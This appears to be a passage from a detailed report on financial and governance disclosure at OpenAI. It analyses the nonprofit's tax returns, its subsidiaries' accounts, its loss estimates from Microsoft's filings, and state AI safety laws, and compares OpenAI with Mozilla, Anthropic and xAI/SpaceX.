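|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities leased to an affiliate | – | $3,752,097 | $2,426,005 | – |
| Shared facilities or other assets | $3,593,788 | $421,900 | – | Yes, no amount |
| Shared staff | $211,009 | – | $62,675 | – |
| Expenses that an affiliate reimbursed | $228,827 | $4,113,078 | $535,966 | Yes, no amount |
| Services from an affiliate | – | – | – | Yes, no amount |

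The amount listed for shared facilities in 2021 is so close to the amount for leased facilities in 2022 that both are probably for the same building. The 2022 reimbursement is close to the sum of that year's other two amounts, so it probably covers the same money. In that case, adding all three would count most of it twice. The reimbursements in 2021 and 2023 were much smaller and must have covered something else.

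Still, the Schedule R amounts showed dealings that appear nowhere else in the return. In 2023 the nonprofit leased facilities worth $2.4 million to OpenAI Global but reported no rental income or spending on premises that year. It seems to have subtracted the affiliate's rent from its own and recorded only the difference. The nonprofit also reported paying $53,720 to two officers but listed no salary expenses, presumably because the affiliate covered them.

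OpenAI gave no amounts for 2024. The rules allow this because it answered no when asked about controlled entities and about transfers to tax-exempt organizations that are not charities. It gave the same answers for 2023, using the same accounting firm, but reported amounts anyway. Either OpenAI had been volunteering the figures and stopped, or someone reread the instructions and found that the figures were optional.

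The sums may also have been small. By the end of 2024 the nonprofit had no property or equipment left on its books, reported no leases to affiliates, and owed an affiliate $44,762.

The nonprofit reported no legal fees in 2024, although Elon Musk sued it and the rest of OpenAI that year and its board was considering how to restructure the group. The affiliates presumably supplied the lawyers or paid for them, which would fit the "yes" for services on Schedule R. Parent companies often share lawyers with their subsidiaries, and this is not improper in itself. But the nonprofit was about to negotiate the terms of its own stake with the company below it, so it would be useful to know how much of its advice that company was paying for. Charities leave donated services out of their revenue, so the "yes" on Schedule R is the only sign of them.

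### The return for 2025

The New York Times covered the next return on December 1, 2026, two weeks after the extended deadline and 13 months after the recapitalization. According to the passage Slashdot quotes, the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025, making it the largest US charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The nonprofit awarded about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations that year.

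The public had some information during those 13 months, because OpenAI had announced a value of about $130 billion for the stake when the exchange closed. The return added a figure for the share rights and a later value for the equity. If the nonprofit still held 26% at the end of the year, the equity value of $140.2 billion implies that the whole company was worth about $539 billion, compared with $500 billion in October. The figure was nearly a year old when it came out, and the newspaper noted that the stake had almost certainly gained value since.

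The IRS doesn't require a charity to support such numbers with an appraisal or to name the valuer, even for $167 billion. On Schedule D, a charity with large holdings of private securities only has to list each type, its value, and whether that value is the cost or the year-end market value. Financial derivatives and closely held equity have separate lines, which may be why the total was reported in two parts.

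The $41 million in grants is about 0.02% of that total, but the nonprofit held the new shares for only 65 days of 2025 and started the year with about $14 million. Unless it had promised many of the grants without yet paying them, at least $27 million must have come in during the year from a sale, a loan or a gift. The revenue pages and Schedule R should show which.

Schedule R may also have become more informative. If OpenAI Group is now a controlled entity, as seems likely, the nonprofit must report the amounts of its larger transactions with the company.

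### What private foundation status would mean

The OpenAI Foundation has more money than any private foundation in the country, but as a public charity it has no minimum payout and no limit on how much of a company it can own.

If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, the 5% payout rule would require about $8.35 billion a year on assets of $167 billion, or roughly 200 times what it granted in 2025. The requirement for 2025 would have been lower, about $1.5 billion leaving aside the old claim, because foundations count an asset only for the part of the year they hold it, which here was 65 days. The Foundation would have had until the end of 2026 to pay that amount. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a brief item on a Chinese technology news site, reports that the Foundation has approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred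 million dollars. It would therefore probably have missed the first target, but not by an extreme margin.

The Foundation would presumably have to sell shares to raise most of the full $8.35 billion. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, a 26% stake would shrink to less than 16% in a decade, even if OpenAI issued no new shares. Foundations can leave out assets that they use directly for charitable work. OpenAI might argue that controlling an AI company is its charitable work, but that would be hard to argue about shares that it also presents as the source of its grant money.

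The 20% limit on voting stock, which also counts insiders' shares, would be worse for the Foundation. If votes were proportional to shares, the Foundation would be at least six percentage points over the limit and would have to dispose of about $32 billion of stock. But the regulations normally measure voting stock by the power to elect directors, and the Foundation says it alone appoints the whole board. By that measure, it could sell billions of dollars of ordinary shares and still be over the limit. To comply, it would have to give up control of OpenAI, which the structure is meant to preserve. The tax for not complying is 10% of the value of the excess holding each year, and eventually 200%.

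The public can learn more from Form 990-PF, the return that private foundations file. Foundations can't remove their donors' names from it, and they must report the fair market value of their assets as well as the book value. If OpenAI's nonprofit had been a private foundation from 2019 to 2024, it would have had to publish an annual estimate of what its claim on the profits was worth.

The nonprofit's public charity status depends on the support test. The recapitalization didn't worsen its result because gains on capital assets don't count as support, though dividends and interest do. On the figures for 2020 to 2024, another $14.2 million of investment income would have pushed its public support below a third. A dividend of 0.01% on the nonprofit's shares in OpenAI Group would pay that much. A large gift from the company would also lower the nonprofit's public support, because of the 2%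 limit. If the missing $27 million for 2025 was a gift from the company, and the nonprofit received nothing else that year, its public support would have dropped to about 17%. It would still be a public charity for 2025, because passing the test in one year also covers the next, and after that it could try to qualify under the 10% test.

This gives the Foundation a tax reason to keep its OpenAI shares, although a financial adviser would normally suggest that a charity with nearly all its wealth in one company diversify. If it sold $10 billion of shares and bought bonds that pay 4%, it would earn $400 million a year. Over time, it would then need about $200 million a year in gifts from the public to keep public support above a third of its total support, or about $44 million to keep it above 10%. It received $4,433 in such gifts in 2024. It could avoid the problem by spending the proceeds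 quickly or by buying other shares that pay no dividends.

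## Disclosure rules that reach the affiliates

The charity's Form 990 names its affiliates but leaves out their accounts, and few other US rules require the affiliates to disclose them. A private American company does not have to publish its revenue, profit, debts or contracts, and the tax code forbids the IRS from releasing its tax returns. If one affiliate pays another a billion dollars to use a model, the public ordinarily does not learn of the payment.

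State company registers add little information about affiliates. Founders of a Delaware LLC need to file only its name and the address of an agent who accepts legal papers. A Delaware corporation such as OpenAI Group PBC must also name its directors and one officer each year, but not its shareholders. Companies register separately in other states where they do business. The North Carolina Secretary of State's *OpenAI, L.L.C* page lists an application from July 2024, two notices about addresses and agents, and an annual report, which in that state covers officials and addresses but doesn't include accounts.

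A federal law required many small companies to tell the Treasury which people owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, using an interim rule that it could revise. The exemption made little difference to outsiders, because the ownership database was never public. The law had already exempted charities, many of their subsidiaries and most large operating companies from the start.

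### State charity filings

California requires charities that operate there to register with its attorney general, who posts many of their filings online. On the annual renewal form, a charity must say whether it had any contract, loan, lease or other financial deal with a director or officer, or with an entity in which one of them had a financial interest. If so, it must give details. A lease from OpenAI's nonprofit to OpenAI Global would count if a director held any stake in OpenAI Global.

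California's audit rule could reveal far more. Charities with revenue of at least $2 million must prepare audited statements that follow standard accounting principles and make them available to the public within nine months of the year's end. OpenAI's nonprofit probably had at least that much revenue again in 2025, when it gave away about $41 million. If so, its 2025 statements should have been available by the end of September 2026.

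The contents of the charity's financial statements depend on whether OpenAI Group is consolidated into them. If the accountants treat the charity's power to appoint the company's directors as a majority voting interest, the statements should include all of the company's revenue, losses and debts. A rule meant for ordinary charities would then make the group's accounts public before any stock market listing did. Otherwise, the company could appear as a single investment. OpenAI's past practice is not encouraging, since it gave Wired only a narrow financial statement in 2023.

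### Accounts in Britain and Ireland

Companies in Britain and Ireland have to file accounts even if they are private. OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* and City AM's *OpenAI: ChatGPT maker's UK earnings skyrocket* give these figures for OpenAI's subsidiaries there at the end of 2024.

| | OpenAI Ireland | OpenAI UK |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | €0.9 million | £42.4 million |
| Owed to the company | €127.6 million | £13.7 million |
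| Owed by the company to the rest of the group | €100.9 million | £39.8 million |
| Profit for the year | About €0.4 million | £4.1 million |
| Shareholders' funds | €0.4 million | £6.2 million |
| Staff | 17 | 55 |

The Irish company filed no profit and loss account, so the profit in the table is the increase in its retained profits, which assumes it paid no dividend. Irish law allowed this because the company counted as small, which normally means meeting two of three limits on turnover, assets and staff. Its assets of €129 million were far above the limit, so it presumably met the other two. It had few staff, and it treats itself as an agent when it sells to customers, so it counts only its own share of each sale as revenue.

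The Currency, an Irish business news site, reports that OpenAI's Irish company began providing OpenAI's services directly to EU users on February 15, 2024. At the end of that year, other OpenAI companies owed it €127.2 million, and it owed them €100.9 million. The difference, €26.3 million, is close to the €27.0 million it owed in value-added tax (VAT). Another group company probably collected European customers' payments on the Irish company's behalf. The Irish company would then have owed most of that money back to the group for the service and the rest to tax authorities.

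The VAT also gives a rough idea of sales. At a typical European rate of 21%, €27 million of tax corresponds to about €128 million of sales. That would cover only the period since the last VAT payment, probably a quarter, and would leave out sales to many business customers, who account for the tax themselves.

The Irish subsidiary's parent pays it under a "cost-plus" arrangement, which covers its costs and adds a margin. Its profit therefore depends on how much it spends and does not measure what OpenAI earns in Europe. Multinationals commonly use such arrangements to satisfy tax authorities that each subsidiary earns a reasonable return.

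A subsidiary does not have to disclose its transactions with the rest of its group if the group controls all its votes. OpenAI Ireland used this accounting exemption, so its accounts show what the companies owed each other on December 31, but not what they paid each other during the year or what the payments were for.

The notes do help with the group's structure. The 2024 Schedule R traces control of the Irish company through OpenAI LLC to OpenAI GP LLC, while the Irish accounts name OpenAI Global as an intermediate parent. Both can be true if OpenAI Global owned OpenAI LLC while OpenAI GP LLC managed it. That would also help explain how the nonprofit could have no "controlled entity". The accounts also mention an "Employee Vehicle" through which staff held indirect profits interests in OpenAI Global. They don't identify it, but Aestas LLC is an obvious candidate.

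The parent seems to have funded its British subsidiary with cash, since the £39.8 million the subsidiary owed the group is close to the £42.4 million it had in the bank. City AM reports that the parent is not expected to be repaid, although the subsidiary listed the money among its short-term debts. The published figures leave about £8.8 million of other liabilities unexplained. Some of this could be employee equity, which the Irish company counts as a liability.

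OpenAI's UK company also has to publish a tax strategy. OpenAI's *UK Tax Strategy* (2025) describes how senior staff and outside advisers handle tax risks, but the law doesn't require a company to say how much tax it pays. Britain's public register of people with significant control over companies is unlikely to help either, because it is designed to identify the individuals behind a company, and a charity at the top of a group has no individual owner.

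All these accounts are out of date for a company growing this fast. OpenAI had about 200 people in London by April 2026, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. It plans to have 450 employees in Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI to create 200 jobs in Dublin* (2026). The accounts should at least get longer, because companies of that size can't keep using the exemptions for small ones. Endole's business data page *Openai UK Ltd* lists September 30, 2026 as the deadline for the UK company's 2025 accounts.

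### Private investors and employees

A private company that sells shares in the United States normally uses an exemption from registering the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The most common exemption requires a short public notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The notice lists the directors, the executives, the amount raised and the number of investors. It doesn't include financial statements, the share price or the investors' names. A company can avoid filing Form D by relying on a more general exemption for private offerings.

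A company that grants employees more than $10 million of equity in a year under the SEC's main exemption for such grants must give them recent financial statements and a description of the risks, but it can require them to keep the information confidential. According to the Irish accounts, OpenAI also uses outside valuations when it grants equity, so the group has repeatedly had professional estimates of its worth that the public has never seen.

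A Delaware PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public purpose. Delaware lets the company keep this report private, but in the restructuring agreements that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured in October 2025, OpenAI agreed that OpenAI Group would publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain expected the first report soon and asked OpenAI to explain in it which directors are independent and what staff and money the charity has for supervising the company.

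Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's finances was leaked by people with access to these private documents. Zitron used leaked audited accounts to report 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion, costs of $12.4 billion and a net loss of $5.09 billion. People familiar with the matter confirmed the leak's 2025 figures to the Financial Times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). By those figures, research and development cost OpenAI over $19 billion that year, and sales and marketing cost it nearly $6 billion.

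Figures that a company gives investors privately can be harder to interpret than audited ones. OpenAI had indicated that its September 2026 revenue was running at $70 billion a year, then gave investors a figure $20 billion lower (The Irish Times, *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication*, 2026). *OpenAI sees quarterly revenue rise by nearly 50% to $10bn* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that revenue for the whole quarter was $10 billion, or $40 billion at an annual rate. The lower September figure is compatible with this if sales rose steeply during the quarter, but the $70 billion figure is much harder to reconcile with it. Securities fraud law also covers private fundraising, but an outsider who sees only press reports can't tell how OpenAI defined either number.

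### What a stock market listing would add

When OpenAI filed its confidential draft prospectus in June 2026, it wrote, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Morningstar, *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain*). It added that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By December 1 the listing was expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI was still trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors had shown too little interest in a larger round.

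The confidential stage lets SEC staff comment on a draft before competitors see it. A company must make the prospectus public at least 15 days before its formal presentations to investors begin, so the public might not see it until well into 2027. Friar told the Associated Press that once a company is public, "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you" (Fortune, 2026).

A prospectus for a company of this size includes three years of audited results, executive pay, important contracts, a list of significant subsidiaries and the name of every holder of more than 5% of the voting shares. The rule on related-party transactions is the most useful for tracing what passes between the charity and the company. It requires the company to describe dealings above $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a holder of more than 5% has a material interest. The OpenAI Foundation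 holds far more than 5%, so its larger dealings with OpenAI Group should appear with dollar amounts, as should Microsoft's.

Transactions within the group would still be largely invisible. If Harbor Labs pays its Irish subsidiary $10 million, one company's expense is the other's income, and the two cancel out in the group accounts. A prospectus for OpenAI Group could disclose a payment to the charity but omit the €100.9 million that OpenAI's Irish company owed the rest of the group.

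A prospectus also has to explain the rights attached to each class of shares. Not For Private Gain says the charity's power to appoint and remove directors comes from a special class called Class N stock. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that this power and the safety committee's contractual rights would remain after a listing. Investors will also want to know, because the answer affects how much power their own votes carry.

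### Estimating OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's accounts

Until OpenAI goes public, its partners' accounts are one of the few regular sources of audited or reviewed figures on its finances. Microsoft (2025), which uses the equity method, reported that its share of OpenAI's losses reduced its net income by $3,086 million in the quarter to September 2025, up from $523 million a year earlier.

Dividing Microsoft's share of the loss by its percentage stake gives an estimate of OpenAI's total loss, but there were two possible figures for each. Microsoft's share was $3,086 million after its tax savings and about $4.1 billion before tax. Microsoft owned 27% after the October recapitalization. Before that it owned 32.5%, leaving aside the effect of recent funding rounds, according to Deep Quarry, a financial newsletter.

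| Microsoft's recorded loss | OpenAI's loss with a 27% stake | OpenAI's loss with a 32.5% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $3.086 billion (after tax) | $11.4 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $4.1 billion (before tax) | $15.2 billion | $12.6 billion |

The Deep Dive's *Microsoft Filing Implies $11.5B Loss For OpenAI* used the after-tax figure and the 27% stake. Deep News' *Microsoft's Financial Report Suggests OpenAI May Have Incurred $12 Billion Loss* reports that an analyst at the research firm Bernstein used the other pair of figures and calculated a loss of more than $12 billion.

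The analyst's method is better because Microsoft's tax savings don't reduce OpenAI's loss and the 27% stake did not exist until after the quarter ended. Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter* reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the new agreement had no effect on the quarter and the increase came entirely from OpenAI's losses. The Deep Dive's answer is close to the analyst's because its two errors partly cancel out.

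The $12.6 billion figure is approximate. If funding rounds had already diluted Microsoft's stake to 30%, the loss would be $13.7 billion. Microsoft's share of losses might also have depended on its contractual rights under the profit caps rather than on a fixed percentage.

The figure also doesn't show how much cash OpenAI spent. The estimate for one quarter is about 60% of the $20.92 billion operating loss in the leaked accounts for all of 2025, but only a third of that year's net loss of about $38.5 billion. The estimate probably includes large accounting charges. Under US rules, some early investors' rights count as liabilities, so OpenAI records a loss on them when its valuation rises, without paying anyone. TechCentral.ie puts that charge at $30 billion for 2025, below Zitron's figure of $41.55 billion, which may include more items.

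The method stopped working in the quarter to March 2026, when OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by only $14 million, according to Microsoft. Dividing by 27% gives a loss of about $52 million, which is implausibly small for a company that had spent $34 billion the year before. In the next quarter, OpenAI added $480 million to Microsoft's net income. A probable reason is that OpenAI was selling new shares at high prices. Such sales lower Microsoft's percentage but can raise the value of its share of OpenAI's assets. Microsoft records that increase as a gain, which can hide a large operating loss.

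Microsoft also chooses how clearly to show the effect. Its annual report for the year to June 2025 listed $4.7 billion as "other, net" with no breakdown, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense*. Microsoft voluntarily adds a separate OpenAI figure to its quarterly announcements to help its own investors.

### AI safety laws

California's SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million threshold, but a developer doesn't have to publish the total or list the affiliates it counted.

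A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from its most powerful models. When it releases a new one, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the published documents, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

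OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI can be penalized for violating the framework. The coalition Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily. For example, the older document commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while under the new one OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input". The coalition also complains that the older framework, last updated in April 2025, doesn't reflect the division between the charity and the PBC. Readers therefore can't learn from it that a committee of the charity's board can stop a release.

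New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has rules on safety frameworks and incident reports similar to those in SB 53. As amended in 2026, it appears to go further on ownership by requiring large developers to identify their main owners to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

These laws require developers to disclose their safety practices, but not transactions within their corporate group. A developer could comply with both laws while its charity sold it valuable research for a dollar. New York's ownership disclosures would add little about OpenAI, whose two largest shareholders are already known, but they could be useful for a private lab that has never said who owns it.

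## How other groups are built and what they publish

OpenAI has a charity at the top and no publicly traded shares, and either fact could explain why outsiders know so little about its business. Comparing it with other groups helps separate the two explanations. Mozilla also has a charity above private companies. Anthropic and xAI, two of OpenAI's competitors, have never had a nonprofit parent. Both were private until 2026, when shares in Anthropic and in xAI's new owner, SpaceX, began trading.

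### Mozilla

The Mozilla Foundation, a California charity, owns and controls what Mozilla calls "a family of social purpose businesses". The largest, Mozilla Corporation, makes the Firefox browser. The group also includes MZLA Technologies Corporation, which runs the email program Thunderbird, and a venture capital arm, according to The Libre News' *Behind Mozilla's Finances*. In 2023 Mozilla added Mozilla.ai, which builds open-source AI tools.

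The Mozilla Foundation owns all of Mozilla Corporation, so it has all the votes and a claim on all the profit, and nobody has had to negotiate profit caps, a warrant or a percentage stake. The Foundation kept the Mozilla and Firefox trademarks and licenses them to the corporation for a royalty. OpenAI's nonprofit contributed its early research instead, and has never reported a royalty. Mozilla Corporation is a controlled entity under the tax code because the Foundation owns it outright, so the Foundation has to report the royalty amount on Schedule R.

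The biggest difference between Mozilla and OpenAI is in their accounts. For years, Mozilla has published audited statements for the whole group alongside the Foundation's Form 990. The group's 2023 revenue was about $653 million. Roughly three quarters of that was royalties, mostly from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Accounting rules require a business to disclose heavy dependence on one customer, so readers can also track how much of the royalty income comes from a single search contract. OpenAI's returns contain no comparable information about Microsoft.

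The Libre News points out that the audited statements treat Mozilla as a single entity, which makes it hard to tell the Foundation's money from the companies'. A reader can partly separate the two by subtraction. Suppose a group has consolidated revenue of $500 million, and the charity's own return shows $40 million, of which $25 million is a royalty from its subsidiary. The royalty cancels out in the group accounts, so the charity brought in $15 million from outside and the companies brought in the other $485 million. A reader can't do this for OpenAI, because they have only the charity's figure and no consolidated total.

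Mozilla also publishes a written explanation of its results. Mozilla Corporation's operating earnings fell sharply in 2023, which Mozilla attributed partly to spending on social apps, security products, virtual reality and generative AI, including the purchase of Fakespot, a shopping tool that detects fake reviews. In early 2024 the corporation closed the social and virtual reality projects and made room for AI products such as Llamafile, which packs a language model into a single file that runs on an ordinary computer. Most private companies tell the public less about a bad year, but Mozilla's group accounts don't show whether the AI ventures make or lose money.

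The law requires some of this openness. California's audit rule covers a charity of Mozilla's size, and a charity that owns all of a company can hardly avoid consolidating it in its accounts. Mozilla chooses to disclose the rest. Mozilla Foundation's *Annual Reports and Financials* links to the articles, the bylaws and the letters granting tax exemption, as well as the returns and audits, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit no longer offers its bylaws to the public. Mozilla's accounts appear no sooner than a tax return, however. Its 2024 statements accompanied its report for 2025.

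### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a Delaware PBC. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It has the Long-Term Benefit Trust in place of a charity. The trust has up to five trustees and elects most of the board.

The trust gets this power from Class T, a special class of stock that Anthropic created in 2023 after a fundraising round. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the number of directors the trust could elect was to rise in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's lawyers presented the trust as an addition to the ordinary PBC form. Shareholders normally choose a PBC's directors, and the trust was meant to give that choice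 to people with no money at stake.

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
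| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |

(OpenAI also has a Class N, but there it carries the charity's power over the board.)

Classes F and T consist of one share each. The trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 17, 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one without changing the trust's powers. The Class F share elects the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a majority of the founders decides how to vote it. If no majority agrees, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which in effect leaves the decision to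 the other shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, Anthropic warns, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

The trust has no economic interest in Anthropic, so the dispute over whether OpenAI's nonprofit received enough for its claim could not arise there. The trust therefore also has no growing endowment to spend on charitable work. Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock, as non-voting shares, into a separate Public Benefit Fund. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), two other charities hold shares that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes under irrevocable proxies. At OpenAI, by contrast, a charity with a minority of the shares chooses the directors.

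The trustees choose their own successors, much as the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit do. But they are separate from the company's directors, and Anthropic (2026) says they hold no equity. In October 2026, four of the five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

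Shortly before the listing, a vacancy left the trust without a majority of the sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed the seven board seats as of October 7. The trust had four, but one had been vacant since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter let the chief executive break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for about five months, Amodei could have carried a vote against all of the trust's directors if the other two directors chosen by shareholders had sided with him. Anthropic's description allows for this, since the company promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" seats, filled or not.

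People also disagree about how easily others could override the trust. A paper comparing OpenAI and Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) covered in June, called Anthropic's model the better one but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the new share classes to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it will run the company only after enough founders have left. In both accounts, the trust is weaker than its right to elect most of the board suggests. But an override would require many people to act together in public, which may be enough to protect the trustees in an ordinary disagreement.

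### What Anthropic published before and after it listed

Anthropic files no Form 990 because it is a taxable company, and the trust does not have to make any public filings about itself, according to loops.

For its first five years, outsiders therefore had little more than the charter, which anyone can buy from Delaware. A LessWrong user bought it in 2024 and posted it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The buyer thought the only new information of even moderate importance was the size of the vote needed to change the trust's arrangements. Willison (2026) used the same documents to track Anthropic's stated purpose. In 2021 it was to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions up to 2024 all had the present wording.

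The charter referred to other agreements that Anthropic had not released, including the trust agreement and a voting agreement that the trust had signed. The charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent, so any rules allowing them to do so had to be in an unreleased document. loops asked Anthropic to publish both agreements. As late as October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust "intransparent".

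Four days later Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits, including the agreements that govern the trust and the founders' share, an investors' rights agreement and a list of subsidiaries. Anyone can read them for free. Anthropic had to disclose this information because it wanted to sell shares, and it had never before been required to tell the public so much about who controls it.

The exhibits also disclose deals that no version of Form 990 would have covered. Broadcom, a chip company, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of cash rent for equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying. Rijo also found that Anthropic had blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, including chip prices and the revenue targets that Google can attach to $30 billion of funding. Securities rules allow a company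 to redact information that is both confidential and not material to investors.

Audited results also show how much of a loss is real spending, which is hard to determine for OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic recorded a loss of about $80 billion from revaluing convertible notes as its share price rose. Its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. OpenAI has had similar accounting charges, but outsiders learned about them from leaks and had to guess at the rest from Microsoft's results.

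The documents contain less about whether Anthropic serves its purpose. Anthropic assesses its own progress in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), under five headings that range from the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits widely. The trust contributes a closing commentary, and the company plans to publish a report every year. This is more than Delaware requires of a PBC, but Anthropic chose the headings and the evidence. Experts told the Associated Press that its governance structure gives it wide leeway over how to measure public benefit, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit becomes costly.

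Few people could take Anthropic to court over such a conflict. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance profit and purpose, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so the $2 million threshold is far easier to meet than the 2% one. A wealthy individual who cares about AI safety could now buy enough shares to sue. The trust agreement also lets the company, and groups of long-standing shareholders with a large enough stake, enforce the trust's terms, but it doesn't give that right to members of the public who don't own shares.

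### xAI, X and SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in Nevada in March 2023. A copy of the Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023) shows that a month later the state's online record for the company contained only its name, number, type, status and dates, and a list of two filings. xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, with the aim of having a "material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of that impact and a published report.

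xAI gave up the status in May 2024, and almost nobody noticed. A year later Fortune (2025) still listed it among the AI companies that were PBCs. So did Musk's own lawyer, in a court filing against OpenAI that same month, according to a video description on Dailymotion. The change came to light when a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the Nevada records and CNBC reported on them. xAI had never published an impact report.

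MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* notes that Musk was suing OpenAI over its change of direction when xAI dropped its public benefit status. The change was on the public state register for the whole year, but only people who checked the register would have seen it. xAI didn't have to announce the change or get a regulator's approval. By contrast, OpenAI spent nearly a year negotiating its recapitalization with two attorneys general, who had a say because a charity was involved.

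In March 2025 Musk's xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in a share exchange that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. In February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in another share exchange that valued xAI at $250 billion.

In a share exchange, the target's owners swap their shares for shares in the buyer, and the target becomes a subsidiary. It keeps its data, computers, staff and contracts, so nobody has to list or price them one by one. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shares to swap, so moving assets out of it in 2019 was more complicated.

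Other shareholders are at risk because the same person has a stake in both the buyer and the target. If someone owns 60% of the target and 40% of the buyer, and the buyer overpays by $20 billion in cash, that person gains $12 billion as a seller and loses $8 billion as a shareholder in the buyer, for a net gain of $4 billion. The buyer's other shareholders lose $12 billion. Payment in shares changes the amounts, but the conflict remains. A funding round in January 2026 had reportedly valued xAI at about $230 billion, which gave SpaceX's price some outside support.

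While all three companies were private, outsiders had little information beyond Musk's announcements and press reports. On May 20, 2026, SpaceX published the registration statement it had filed confidentially seven weeks earlier. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that SpaceX had revenue of $18.67 billion and a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025, and warned that the mergers complicate the figures. When companies with the same controlling owner merge, American accounting rules generally treat them as if they had always been one business and carry the assets over at their old book value. Such a merger therefore gives readers no new independent valuation of the transferred assets.

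The most revealing disclosures were about deals with insiders. Subsidiaries linked to xAI owed more than $20 billion under AI equipment leases with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* describes these leases and smaller dealings among Musk's companies. A similar lease between an OpenAI affiliate and a director's firm would not appear on Form 990.

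A prospectus can still leave out things that investors want to know. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports on a letter complaining that SpaceX had not discussed whether xAI's assets had lost value. The letter cited staff departures and Musk's statement that xAI needed rebuilding. SpaceX may have tested the assets for a loss in value and found nothing to report, but the complaint shows that investors need a document to read before they can challenge a company about what it left out.

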